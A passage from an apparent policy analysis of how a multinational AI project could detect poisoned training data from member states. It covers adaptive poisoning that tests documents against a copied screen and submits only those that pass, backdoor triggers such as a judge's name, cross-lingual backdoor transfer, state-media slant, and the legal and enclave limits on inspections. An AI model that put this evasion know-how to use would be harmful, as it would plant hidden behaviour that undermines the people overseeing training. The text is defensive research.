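None of these favourable results involved a state that had studied the screen beforehand. When an outsider posts 5,000 poisoned documents and a screen catches 95% of them, the operator can see the 4,750 it caught. A contributor with a copy of the screen can test the same 5,000 documents before delivery and submit only the 250 that pass, so the operator's screen will catch none of them.

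Getting a copy of the screen is often easy. The NVIDIA classifier is free to download, and anyone can pay to use a commercial judge. A state can also train small models to check that the poison still works after being revised. Bouaziz and colleagues found that poison made with a model of one size also worked on models of the other sizes they tried.

Experience with other AI defences suggests that this kind of preparation makes a large difference. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against hostile prompts, adapting their methods to each defence and revising their attempts repeatedly. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Poisoning a corpus is slower than attacking a finished model, because the attacker has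 to wait for a training run to see the result. Even so, a screen's catch rate on existing poisoned data is a poor guide to its performance against poisoned data written to pass it.

A joint project could test its own screen the same way, by giving engineers from several members full details of the screen and having them try to slip harmless test documents past it. Nasr and colleagues recommend using people as well as software for such tests. Where they compared the two, human attackers collectively succeeded every time and an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

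### Secret, changing and independent screens

A contributor can't test poisoned documents against a screen it has never seen. If a secret screen caught only 5% of the poisoned documents that pass the public screens, and its errors were independent, it would almost certainly catch at least one of 250. But secrecy alone offers limited protection. Nasr and colleagues attacked one defence that relied on a hidden test, and they succeeded 76% of the time without knowing the test and 95% of the time when they knew it.

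A contributor can learn something about a secret screen from every rejected document. The operator could limit this by screening only after the contributor has signed its manifest, restricting resubmissions, and reporting how many documents it rejected but not which ones. Contributors would reasonably object that the operator could use a secret screen to discriminate against them. A small team from several members could hold the screen and publish its hash before the first delivery, which would prevent anyone from adjusting it later to target a particular state.

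Changing the screen may be more practical than hiding it. The manifests are a fixed record of what each contributor delivered, so members can keep the text and rescan it when better tools appear. A contributor can test its poisoned text against current screens but not future ones. Finding poison later wouldn't undo the training, but the possibility might deter a state that fears exposure.

Using several screens helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent screens that each catch 60% of the poison would together miss only 6.4%. But a perplexity filter, a word-frequency test and a clustering program all look for unusual text, so ordinary-looking poison could pass all three. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking detectors did not solve the problem for hostile prompts either. A better combination might include a judge that reads the text, a gradient test like GradSentry and a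 search for triggers in the finished model. An adaptive poisoner would have to evade all three at once, which is probably harder, although none of these studies tested that combination. Adding screens also adds false alarms, and three screens with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% each could flag up to 78,000 clean documents.

### Rewriting all contributed text

The operator could have a language model rewrite all the contributed text instead of looking for poison. This would destroy triggers that depend on exact strings or odd punctuation, and it weakened Phantom Transfer. Rewriting does little against poison carried by meaning, because a faithful rewrite preserves false content such as a misstated legal rule. In the study of web comments, about two-thirds of the poisoned product claims survived rewriting.

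At the prices assumed earlier for reading and writing, the cost would be roughly as follows.

| Corpus | Small model | Capable model |
|---|---|---|
| 260 billion tokens | $156,000 | $7.8 million |
| 15 trillion tokens | $9 million | $450 million |

Rewriting even the larger corpus with a small model is affordable, but a small model would probably make more mistakes, especially in small languages. Any model may remove dialect, old spelling and legal phrasing, which are among the reasons for asking states for their archives. Rewritten text, like machine-translated text, also no longer matches the contributor's hashes.

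Rewriting the corpus also introduces a new risk, because one model would then write all of it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a model's hidden preference can pass through faithful paraphrases. When the paraphrasing model favoured dolphins, models trained on its text became 18 to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer them, even when the text contradicted that preference. This evidence covers only cases where the paraphraser and the trained model are the same model, and results for other pairs are mixed. But Phantom Transfer did pass between model families, so members would have to agree on a rewriter they all trusted. It would also be better to rewrite only scraped web text and leave statutes and court rulings unchanged.

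## Corpora in languages only the contributing state can review

If somebody poisoned the Spanish text sent to Latam-GPT, people in most of the participating countries could at least read it. Many other states would contribute text in languages that few people in their partner countries can read. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 countries, including Iceland, Georgia and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers. If such a state joined a project, the people best able to check its text would mostly be its own citizens.

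Hashes and signatures work in any language because they depend only on bytes. Checks that depend on meaning are all weaker when only the contributing state can review the language. A sampling audit needs readers from outside that state. A perplexity filter or a language-model judge needs a model trained on plenty of good text in the language, and a word-frequency test needs a trusted collection for comparison. In a small language, much of that text may come from the contributor. *TUBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds that developers built most filtering methods for widely used languages, which makes it easier to slip malicious text into corpora in other languages.

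### What audits of small-language text have found

Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, recruited 51 volunteers to check 205 single-language corpora from five public collections. For each corpus, a volunteer read up to 100 random lines. Fifteen samples contained no correct sentences. In the CCAligned collection, fewer than half of the sentences were correct in 44 of the 65 languages checked. Many lines were in the wrong language, and some were not language at all.

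The volunteers could spot most of these faults even in languages they didn't know, using dictionaries and web searches. Checking a hundred lines of obvious junk took less than two minutes, while a hundred well-formed lines in an unfamiliar language could take two hours. Even then, they were judging only whether the text was acceptable and in the right language, so poisoned text such as an invented court ruling would pass.

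Small languages still have these problems. In *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) repeated the method for Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. One collection, NLLB, nominally contains more than 8.5 million pairs of Lombard and English sentences, but 99% of the sample was unusable. In a newer collection, HPLT 3.0, only 12% of the sample was correct, and much of the rest was in neighbouring languages such as Romansh and Piedmontese. The collection's makers had native or fluent speakers inspect 23 languages, according to *HPLT 3.0* (2025). The text in most of those languages was much better than the Lombard text, though the Bosnian text was mostly Serbian.

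An AI agent can now do part of this work. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) gave an agent access to the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a web corpus in more than a thousand languages. The agent could query statistics on all 26.5 million documents and read up to 300 of them. In all three runs, each costing less than $3, it found a network of 1.4 million machine-generated pages that the corpus's filters had let through. These pages made up 5.3% of the documents and 12.3% of the words. A native speaker then labelled samples without seeing where they came from, and the labels supported six of the agent's seven findings.

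This is cheap and useful, but the network had more than 5,000 times as many pages as a simple backdoor needs. The agent's final rules also relied on metadata such as web addresses, which the contributor would write for a state archive. The agent was not clearly better than a simple sample. When the team showed the same model 300 documents whose language the sorting software had identified with low confidence, the model found more confirmed problems than any agent run, at less than half the cost.

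### How much poison fits into 0.1% of a corpus

Suppose text in a small language makes up 0.1% of a joint corpus of 15 trillion tokens. That is 15 billion tokens, or 15 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. The 250 documents that were enough for a gibberish backdoor would be one in 60,000 of these. The contributing state could hide 100 times as many and still poison less than 0.2% of the documents it delivered.

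The table gives the chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned documents in a random sample, assuming reviewers recognise every one they read.

| Documents read | Equivalent effort | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | One sample the size of Kreutzer and colleagues' | 0.2% |
| 348 | The average per language in *HPLT 3.0* | 0.6% |
| 6,000 | Three volunteers, two hours a week for a year | 10% |
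| 179,000 | Six people working full time for a year | 95% |

A group of states could easily afford to pay six reviewers, but it would have difficulty finding six people outside the contributing state who read the language well, know enough law or medicine to judge the documents, and have no reason to fear that state's government.

### Whether a backdoor crosses into other languages

The other members might accept this risk if poison in a small language affected only that language's speakers. A study by He and colleagues found that the effect may spread to other languages. They fine-tuned models on example requests and answers in up to 12 languages, poisoning a fifth of the examples in one or two of those languages. The trigger was an innocuous sentence at the end of the request, which the team translated for tests in other languages. Each test allowed one answer per request.

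When researchers poisoned the Portuguese and Vietnamese examples for BLOOM, an open multilingual model, the attack success rate averaged 71.3% across all 12 languages and passed 98% in English, French and Chinese. GPT-4o was more vulnerable. After fine-tuning on poisoned French examples alone, it wrongly refused an average of 99.5% of triggered requests across the 12 languages. Across six models, the researchers report success rates above 90% in more than seven languages in various settings.

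A name also worked as a trigger. GPT-4o learned from French examples to refuse requests that mentioned Obama, and then refused them almost every time in other languages, including some with different scripts. A trigger using Judge Quince's name could presumably transfer between languages in the same way.

Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025) got much less consistent results in *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*. They fine-tuned three models to rate the toxicity of sentences in six languages, and poisoned one language at a time so that the meaningless word "cf" would make the models rate a neutral sentence as toxic. The table shows attack success rates, with one answer per sentence, when poisoned examples made up 3.3% of the data.

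| Model | English poison, tested in English | English poison, other five languages | Hindi poison, tested in Hindi | Hindi poison, other five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 51% | 0.6–1.6% | 87% | 0.2–1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 3–45% | 64% | 5–36% |
| Gemma 7B | 99% | 83–100% | 87% | 0.4–1.8% |

More poison did not always make the backdoor spread further. In Gemma, English poison spread to the other languages almost completely at 2.5% of the data and still strongly at 3.3%, but at 4.2% the success rate in those languages fell below 3%. It would be odd if adding poison made a backdoor spread less. The team tried various learning rates and batch sizes, and differences in those settings, or chance, may explain the drop.

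A third result comes from *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, in which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a simplified version of He and colleagues' experiment on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The poison had no effect in the unpoisoned languages in any of 24 tests. This is less reassuring than it looks, because in one of the models English poison worked no more than 1% of the time even in English, so there was little effect that could spread to other languages.

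The most likely explanation for most of this is that a backdoor transfers between languages when the model handles both well and represents them in similar ways. In He and colleagues' tests, transfer was weakest in languages missing from BLOOM's pretraining data, such as Thai and Korean, and GPT-4o was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5. If this explanation is right, frontier models are at greater risk than the small ones in the replication. However, a joint project mainly needs to know whether poison spreads from a small language to large ones, and nobody has tested that properly. The closest case is Hindi, which is very widely spoken but may have made up little of the models' training data, and the results varied by model.

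### Evidence from pretraining

All three studies concern fine-tuning data and used poisoning rates far above those that worked in pretraining. They are therefore a better guide to the risk from example conversations than to the risk from archives.

Souly and colleagues' German backdoor experiment and *Gaperon* (2025) both involve pretraining in more than one language, but neither study tested whether poison confined to one language's documents changes answers in another. *Gaperon* describes models whose developers deliberately planted harmless triggers, each made of three Latin words, that switch the output from English to French or German. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces how such a trigger works inside a model and suggests that the model must already know the target language.

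The closest evidence comes from Waight and colleagues, who studied political slant rather than backdoors. They further pretrained Llama 2 13B on state-scripted Chinese newspaper articles, then gave it ordinary post-training in English. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. The slant spread to other languages, most strongly to Japanese and to Chinese in traditional characters, which share many tokens with the training text. There was also some effect in English.

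The extra training used only these articles, so the experiment doesn't show how many would be needed for the same effect in a mixed corpus. But it shows that pretraining on text in one language can shift a model's answers in another, without a trigger or any intent to poison the model. Waight and colleagues expect such influence to be strongest for a language that is rare in the training data and spoken mostly in one country.

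Slant in a corpus mostly appears in the model's answers in that corpus's language, where outsiders are least likely to see it. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes an audit of GPT-5.5 covering 38 countries. The less open a country's media, the more often answers in its language favoured those in power, compared with answers in English. This is only a correlation, but members who test the joint model only in English could miss such a problem.

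If a backdoor transfers to English, English-speaking testers could find it. A backdoor that works only in the small language would mostly harm the contributor's own citizens, though a government that wants to control what they read might consider that a benefit.

### Translating before review

Machine translation would let any member read the delivery. At the prices assumed earlier, translating all 15 billion tokens would cost about $9,000 with a small model and $450,000 with a capable one, so a project could afford to translate everything.

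Translation should preserve slant and false claims fairly well. Waight and colleagues asked nine people to compare answers that GPT-3.5 had given in Chinese and in English, after both had been translated into the same language. The raters picked the answer originally in Chinese as more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, but did no better than chance on questions unrelated to China.

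Translation can hide a trigger that depends on exact wording. A fluent translation may correct an odd spelling, drop a stray string of characters or turn two dialects into the same standard English. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting a corpus protects the model by removing most such strings. Translating it for review probably removes them too, but only from the reviewer's copy, and the model still trains on the original. Members should therefore search the original text for unusual strings and use the translation only to judge meaning.

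Machine translation is worst for the languages that most need it. A system trained on the NLLB sentence pairs for Lombard would have learned mostly from noise. For some languages, the best available source of clean sentence pairs may be the contributing state's own official translations. A dishonest contributor could then influence the translation system that other members use to check its corpus. Members should at least know what text the system was trained on, and compare two systems on a sample of the corpus.

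### Reviewers whom a state can reach

The people outside a small country who are qualified to review text in its language are mostly emigrants and academics, and its government can put pressure on both. It can refuse to renew an emigrant's passport or question relatives who stayed behind. It can also deny a linguist the visa and archive access that their career may depend on. A reviewer could comply without lying, because overlooking one ruling among thousands looks like an ordinary mistake. The audits of web corpora provide no evidence on how often this would happen, because their reviewers read scraped text that no government had vouched for.

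Šuppa and colleagues hid the source of each document from their annotator. This is good practice but would achieve little here, because anyone reading Icelandic court rulings knows where they came from. Keeping the reviewers' names secret would help more, although the names may leak in a language with 30 qualified outside readers. The test documents used to estimate reviewer sensitivity could also include politically awkward ones, to show whether a reviewer misses those more often than the rest.

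Speakers of related languages are a promising alternative. Kreutzer and colleagues' 51 volunteers covered about 70 languages, partly because one person could judge several Slavic or Turkic languages. A Turkish lawyer with some training might understand a Turkmen ruling well enough to notice unrelated text such as a recipe, and would have no family in Turkmenistan for the government to threaten. Exiles can be biased against the government they fled and may suspect its interference where there is none. Pairing an exile with a reader of a related language would be better than using two of either.

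### A second corpus

Members could also collect their own text in the language and use word-frequency tests to compare it with the delivery. This is realistic for Slovak, which has 26.5 million web documents.

For smaller languages, a separate collection may still contain a lot of text from the same government. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that pages from state media made up less than 1% of the English text in the FineWeb corpora, but 17.8% of the Uyghur, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. These figures include editorially independent public broadcasters, though state-controlled outlets supplied nearly 60% of the Uyghur and Belarusian state media pages.

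Removing known state websites would not solve this. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the documents in a large Chinese web corpus shared long passages with state-coordinated news. Only 12% of those documents came from a known government or news site, and the rest were copies on other sites. A state can also publish text to influence models. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, cites investigations of a pro-Russian network called Pravda, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data.

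A second corpus is therefore most useful if it includes older material that the state can no longer alter, such as printed books in foreign libraries.

### Separate components for each language

The operator could also train the shared parameters only on reviewed text, freeze them, and then train a small set of added parameters on text in the language that outsiders can't review. The software would load the added parameters only for prompts in that language. Its speakers would still benefit from what the shared model had learned, and any poison in their text couldn't affect users of other languages.

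None of the cross-lingual studies tested this design. Its weak point is the software that identifies a prompt's language. Šuppa and colleagues found Czech pages labelled as Slovak, and the Bosnian in HPLT 3.0 shows how easily neighbouring languages are confused. Monitoring the model's internal activity may not help either. In the study of language-switching triggers, classifiers that identified the language from that activity failed to detect the trigger in the model's middle layers.

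Separation has a serious drawback for a project whose members want to learn from one another. A Portuguese lawyer who asked about Icelandic law in Portuguese would get an answer from a model that had not been trained on the Icelandic rulings. The Icelanders would still be exposed to whatever was in the Icelandic text. Separation makes most sense as a temporary measure, until the members have found enough reviewers.

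### Dialect, idiom and local politics

An honest contributor has good reasons to distrust outside reviewers. For example, an Icelander may call a pleasant surprise at the end of something "the raisin at the end of the hot dog", and a reviewer who saw that phrase in a literal translation of a court transcript could easily mistake it for a backdoor trigger.

Spelling causes similar trouble. Lombard has several competing spelling systems, and Signoroni and Rychlý could not always tell which one a text used, even with a native speaker's help. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026) describes a translation corpus for an Amazonian language with the same problem. The corpus records the spelling tradition of every sentence pair, because readers can't interpret a spelling without knowing its tradition. A signed manifest could include the same information, which would let reviewers distinguish a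 regional spelling from a planted string.

Software makes these mistakes too. In the Slovak audit, the agent's one failed finding was that a group of about 74,000 pages came from a machine-translated content farm. The native speaker judged only one of 14 sampled pages to be junk or in the wrong language, about the same rate as in ordinary Slovak web text. If the operator had deleted everything the agent flagged, the corpus would have lost about 74,000 mostly usable documents in a small language.

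Political text is harder to review, because both sides may understand it and still disagree. TildeOpen's developers filter Russian-language text by topic. They argue that Russian law suppresses other views on subjects such as LGBT rights, so what remains on the web reflects the state's position more than society's. This choice is defensible for a developer that selects its own sources, but in a joint project the same rule would remove a member's newspapers because of that member's laws, and the member would call it censorship.

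Reviewers could reduce such disputes by recording why they flagged each document. A second reader can check a strange response tied to a particular name, or a statute with the wrong wording, and the contributor can respond with evidence. If a reviewer objects to an opinion, the members should decide how much weight the source deserves, separately from the procedure for suspected poisoning.

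## Laws that keep data from foreign inspectors

Even if a project finds a qualified outside reader for every language, the law may prevent it from showing them the text. Governments limit foreign access to data with four kinds of rule, and a single archive, such as a military hospital's, could fall under all of them. *Transfer limits* set conditions for sending personal data abroad. *Localisation duties* require organisations to keep data on servers inside the country. *Important-data controls* cover text that officials consider sensitive for security or the economy, whether or not it names anyone. *State secrecy* covers whatever a government has classified.

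### Reading as a transfer in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, allows transfers of personal data to a non-member country only on certain conditions. The regulation doesn't define a transfer. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, set out three tests in its *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023). The GDPR must apply to the exporter, the exporter must make the data available to another organisation, and that organisation must be outside the European Economic Area or be an international body. Showing the data on a screen counts as making it available, so an auditor in Nairobi who opens a Finnish hospital letter over a remote link has received a transfer, even if the software blocks copying.

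If the European Commission has found a country's privacy protection adequate, as it has for Switzerland, data can go there without further safeguards. Otherwise the exporter must provide safeguards. Under the GDPR, these can be a binding, enforceable instrument between public authorities, which needs no special permission from a regulator, but patients must have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies. The GDPR also makes exceptions for particular situations, but they suit one-off transfers better than audits. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Article 49 Derogations for Data Transfers*, direct access to an exporter's database counts as repetitive even if the recipient seldom uses it.

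The position is less clear if the auditor flies to Helsinki. The third test concerns where the receiving organisation is, so a Kenyan ministry might still count as having received what its employee read in Finland. If the Finnish hospital took the auditor on as staff, the reading would probably be internal processing and the transfer rules wouldn't apply, but the auditor would then be working for the organisation being audited.

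An international inspectorate would face the same problem, because the EDPB counts any body set up by agreement between two or more countries as a possible recipient. Its guidelines leave such bodies' legal immunities intact, so the founding treaty would need to settle how patients could complain about inspectors who are immune from lawsuits.

These limits don't apply to auditors from other EU states, who can read the letters without a transfer but still need a lawful reason to see them. The GDPR also doesn't protect the dead, so it doesn't cover court rulings from 1890, though national law may add its own protection.

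### Localisation in Russia and export assessments in China

Since 2015, Russia has required organisations that collect its citizens' personal data to store it in databases in Russia. This rule doesn't by itself stop a foreigner from reading the data. A separate rule limits inspectors more, because it requires organisations to notify the regulator, Roskomnadzor, before sending personal data abroad and allows the regulator to forbid the transfer.

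India's data protection rules, published in November 2025 and taking effect in stages, let the government set conditions on making personal data available to a foreign state or a body under its control. This would probably include official inspectors from another state.

China's Data Security Law, in force since 2021, also covers data that isn't about individuals. It regulates *important data*, meaning any data whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. Exporting such data requires a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under the agency's filing guide, data stored in China counts as exported if a foreign organisation can query it, so reading it from abroad requires the same approval as downloading it.

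Under rules from March 2024, an organisation also needs the assessment if it has exported sensitive personal data, such as medical records, on 10,000 or more people since January 1 of the current year. Below that number, a standard contract or a certificate is usually enough. So an audit sample of 9,000 hospital letters could go abroad under a contract, unless officials classed the letters as important data or the hospital as critical infrastructure. But if the archive held five million letters, 250 of them poisoned, a sample of that size would have only a 36% chance of including any poisoned letters.

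The law also forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. A joint project's inspectorate is probably neither, but a cautious archive would ask the authorities before sharing data with it.

### The American rule depends on who is reading

In *Data Security*, the US Justice Department calls its controls on bulk personal data "effectively export controls" and lists AI development by adversaries among its reasons for them. The controls apply to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz (2026), in *Act before the notice arrives*, report that the controls have been fully in force since October 6, 2025.

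Under the Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), access includes reading and viewing data as well as copying it. The rule covers health data on more than 10,000 Americans and genomic data on more than 100, even if the data is anonymised or encrypted.

This rule therefore would not stop a Japanese inspector from reading American hospital records, although health-privacy law would still apply. If the inspector worked for a Chinese ministry, the rule would prohibit a US hospital from selling or licensing its records to the ministry. The hospital could hire the inspector as a contractor, but only with security measures designed to keep the inspector from seeing the data, so the inspector could do little useful review.

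However, the rule covers only data sales and similar brokerage, plus vendor, employment and investment agreements. An inspection that involved none of these might fall outside it. Residence and employer also matter more than citizenship. A Russian citizen who lives in Germany is not restricted unless they work for the Russian state or a restricted company, or the Attorney General names them individually. An American contributor could use many of the émigré reviewers a project would need for small languages.

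Institutions may still withhold more data than the law requires, since wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. The University of California's *Compliance with the Department of Justice Bulk Data Rule* (2026) warns staff that sharing large research datasets with foreign collaborators may need federal authorisation. There is also pressure for tighter restrictions. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that officials can use existing law to stop American firms selling training data to Chinese AI labs.

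### Classified text

Secrecy laws restrict foreign inspectors the most. States normally show classified documents only to people with a security clearance and a need to see them, and share them with foreigners only under an agreement between the governments. Foreigners who are allowed to read the documents usually can't take any material away. China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, also protects "work secrets", unclassified information whose release would have adverse effects.

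Classified text should be left out of a joint corpus because the finished model might reproduce it for other members. Secrecy is more likely to hinder checks on where unclassified text came from. For example, a defence ministry might deliver harmless engineering manuals but refuse to let anyone visit the archive that holds the originals.

### What the EU's public summary leaves out

Some laws require disclosure. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. For text, the developer selects one of three size ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The developer must also name the large public datasets it used and list the top 10% of scraped web domains by volume. For many private datasets, a general description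 is enough.

The 420,000 tokens used to create the gibberish backdoor would not move a 15-trillion-token corpus into a different size range. A website containing only those 250 documents would probably be too small to appear on the list of domains. If a state had delivered them inside an archive, the summary might list "court rulings, 1950 to 2020", a description that would be equally true with or without the invented rulings. The developer also has to rely on the contributor's description of the data.

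The Act's confidential documentation for regulators gives more detail on the data's provenance and on how the developer selected and cleaned it. It still describes whole datasets, so a regulator would have no reason to notice one ruling by Judge Quince. Neither duty gives another member state a right to read the corpus.

### Five million hospital letters

Suppose Finland offers five million hospital discharge letters to a project with several members outside the EU, but foreign inspectors are not allowed to see the raw text.

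The other members could reasonably ask why a model may be trained on letters that its inspectors may not read. Models can repeat their training data, as Furukawa and Oprea's extraction attack showed, and European regulators stated in 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. If every member is going to receive the model's parameters, Finland would have to remove identifying details from the letters before training. Once it had done that properly, inspectors could read the cleaned letters used for training, and only the originals would stay closed to them.

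Cleaning is often imperfect, though. A letter about a rare disease in a village of 300 people may identify the patient without naming anyone. Finland might accept that risk for training at a site in Helsinki, with filters on the model's answers, but refuse to let foreign officials browse the letters. These checks should still be possible:

| Check | What leaves Finland | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
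| Dataset commitment | A 32-byte root | Poison added before hashing |
| Inventory | Number of letters per hospital and year | False text behind correct totals |
| Rerunning the cleaning program in Finland | The program and matching hashes | Poison already in the originals |
| Random sample, read by reviewers from Finland or other EU states | Their findings | Poison they overlook or keep quiet about |
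| Automated screen, run in Finland | Number of suspicious letters | Poison written to pass the screen |
| Tests of the finished model | The model's answers | Triggers that nobody tries |

Sampling is the most valuable of these. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned letters, reviewers would have to read about 60,000 letters, which would take two people roughly a year. Finland has an advantage because Sweden, another EU member state, has many Finnish speakers who could review the letters inside the EU. China and Russia have no such arrangement with a neighbour.

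Court archives are usually easier to inspect, because many courts publish their rulings with the parties' names removed. Foreign inspectors can read these rulings and look up the case numbers in the court's register to check that they exist. Family cases and sealed files would need the same treatment as the hospital letters.

### Inspectors in the host's building

A joint project can widen its choice of readers by bringing them to the data. Arms control offers several precedents, including the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear tests at each other's sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) credits the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. A joint project could hold a similar trial on an archive that nobody objects to showing.

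Bucknall and colleagues also describe the Open Skies Treaty, under which members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The observed state may search the aircraft for unauthorised sensors or require the visitors to use one of its own aircraft. In a data inspection, the host would want to search the visitors' laptops or supply the computers itself. But a computer supplied by the host could display a harmless letter in place of a poisoned one and still report the correct hash. The visitors could instead bring two identical machines and let the host choose one to take apart while they worked on the other. The host would wipe or keep the machine they had used before they left.

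Huawei's source code went through a comparable inspection. From 2010, the company paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where engineers with British security clearances examined the software in its telecoms equipment. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that the engineers couldn't be certain that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. With a corpus, hashes would let the members confirm that the data they inspected was the data used in training, provided that they also verify the training run.

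Visitors who may not take any text home also can't prove what they found, such as a discharge letter that turns into a recipe. The host could let them take the letter's hash and the 23 other hashes that link it to the root hash. A second team could then demand that exact letter, and the host couldn't substitute a clean one. The host could still leave embarrassing records out of the archive, or write poisoned records that a visitor wouldn't recognise in a week of reading.

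### A program that releases only a verdict

If foreigners may not read the text at all, a program might be able to inspect it for them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a trusted execution environment, or enclave, could let countries test each other's AI models by running only code that both had approved. For a data inspection, the host would load its encrypted letters into the enclave. The program would recompute the Merkle root to confirm that these were the letters the host had committed to, screen them and report how many looked suspicious. The processor would sign a statement identifying the program that had run.

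The host would physically possess the processor. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and later work supports them. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. A host with such a key could forge the signed statement and report any result it liked. Scher and Thiergart suggest that physical inspections can often make up for weak technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes small computing clusters that all sides help to guard, but lists building them as work still to be done.

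Nuclear inspectors have tried the same idea. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a device that would measure classified plutonium and show only a green or a red light. Engineers built prototypes, but none has been used under a treaty. Part of the difficulty was that the host wouldn't let visitors dismantle a device that had measured classified material, so the visitors had little reason to trust it.

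Medical researchers have had more success. Since 2020, users of OpenSAFELY, a system for analysing English health records, have written programs using dummy data, then sent them to run on the real records of tens of millions of patients. They see only the results, after staff have checked that these identify nobody. This shows that the method works at scale, but these researchers trust the people who hold the records.

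An enclave also conflicts with keeping the screening program secret, because a contributor that approves the program line by line can test its poison against it. As a possible compromise, a host could in principle run a program it had never read on a machine with no network connection and a strict cap on output. A thousand yes-or-no answers can reveal at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, about as much as one long sentence. Few health ministries would be comfortable with this arrangement, and a malicious program might leak more through its timing or power use.

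Someone must also read the letters the program flags. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it would flag about 500 harmless letters out of five million. If only the host's staff may open the flagged letters, the host decides which alarms were false.

### De-identified samples

The host could instead send a sample abroad with the identifying details removed. In Europe, whether this is lawful may depend on who receives it. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's top court held that such data is personal if the recipient could identify people by means it is reasonably likely to use (White & Case, 2026). A foreign linguist probably couldn't identify a patient from a letter with the names removed. A foreign government with travel and insurance records might, so the same sample could be personal data if sent to the government but not if sent to the linguist.

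EU law may change again. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU governments agreed in October 2026 to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. Under the American rule, de-identification wouldn't help an inspector from one of the six countries.

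De-identification can also hide poisoning from reviewers. If the host removes every judge's name from the sample but leaves the names in the training text, reviewers won't see that the strange rulings all mention the same judge. The members should accept only samples whose hashes match those of the text used for training. If a host considers that text too sensitive to show, it should redact it further and train the model on the redacted version.

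### Treaty rights of access

A treaty could remove many of the legal obstacles at once, and the members would need some founding agreement anyway. The GDPR's route for public authorities could cover the treaty if patients kept their legal remedies. China's privacy law allows personal data to leave the country under the terms of a treaty China has joined. The American rule exempts transactions that an international agreement authorises, and its examples include a 1979 agreement with China on science and technology. It also exempts work under a contract, grant or other agreement with the US government. The rule would therefore probably obstruct a private hospital more than a project that the US government had joined.

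Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so, perhaps because the demand amounts to a public accusation. Routine random inspections avoid this problem because every member is subject to them.

A state under inspection would keep some control even under a strong treaty. States can reject individual IAEA inspectors, and a government could use a similar right to exclude the few outsiders who read its language well. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a state may also restrict what inspectors see to protect sensitive information, provided they can still reach a credible conclusion about undeclared nuclear material. A corpus treaty could borrow that standard, but it would be harder to apply. A state could hide all the poisoned data by withholding 1% of an archive, whereas covering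 a machine at a nuclear site hides only that machine.

### Duty or pretext

A Finnish archivist who shows a patient's letter to an unauthorised foreign official may be committing an offence, even if they support the project. A government with something to hide would cite the same statute to refuse access. Inspectors who can't see the text often can't tell whether a refusal is meant to obey the law or to conceal something.

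A state's legal reason for refusing inspection is more convincing if it rests on a privacy law 20 years older than the project than on a secrecy order issued the week after the sample was drawn. It also helps to know whether the state refuses its own foreign research partners, and whether it will accept an enclave or a reviewer from a neutral country. But officials can extend a category like "important data" at any time, sometimes for good reasons. A 2009 American executive order forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, which suggests that some officials had considered doing so.

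Baker and colleagues note that a verification regime could presume that a state that refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That would be unfair to an archive that is legally barred from cooperating. The members could instead require each contributor to declare, before signing its manifest, which documents no outsider may inspect by any route. Those documents would stay out of the joint corpus, or train only a separate component that the contributor keeps in its own country. For everything else, the contributor could not cite secrecy as a reason for failing to produce a document that reviewers had sampled. The members then wouldn't have to judge anyone's motives, although they would lose some good text from states that have strict laws but nothing to hide.

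## Training runs that leave out one contributor's data

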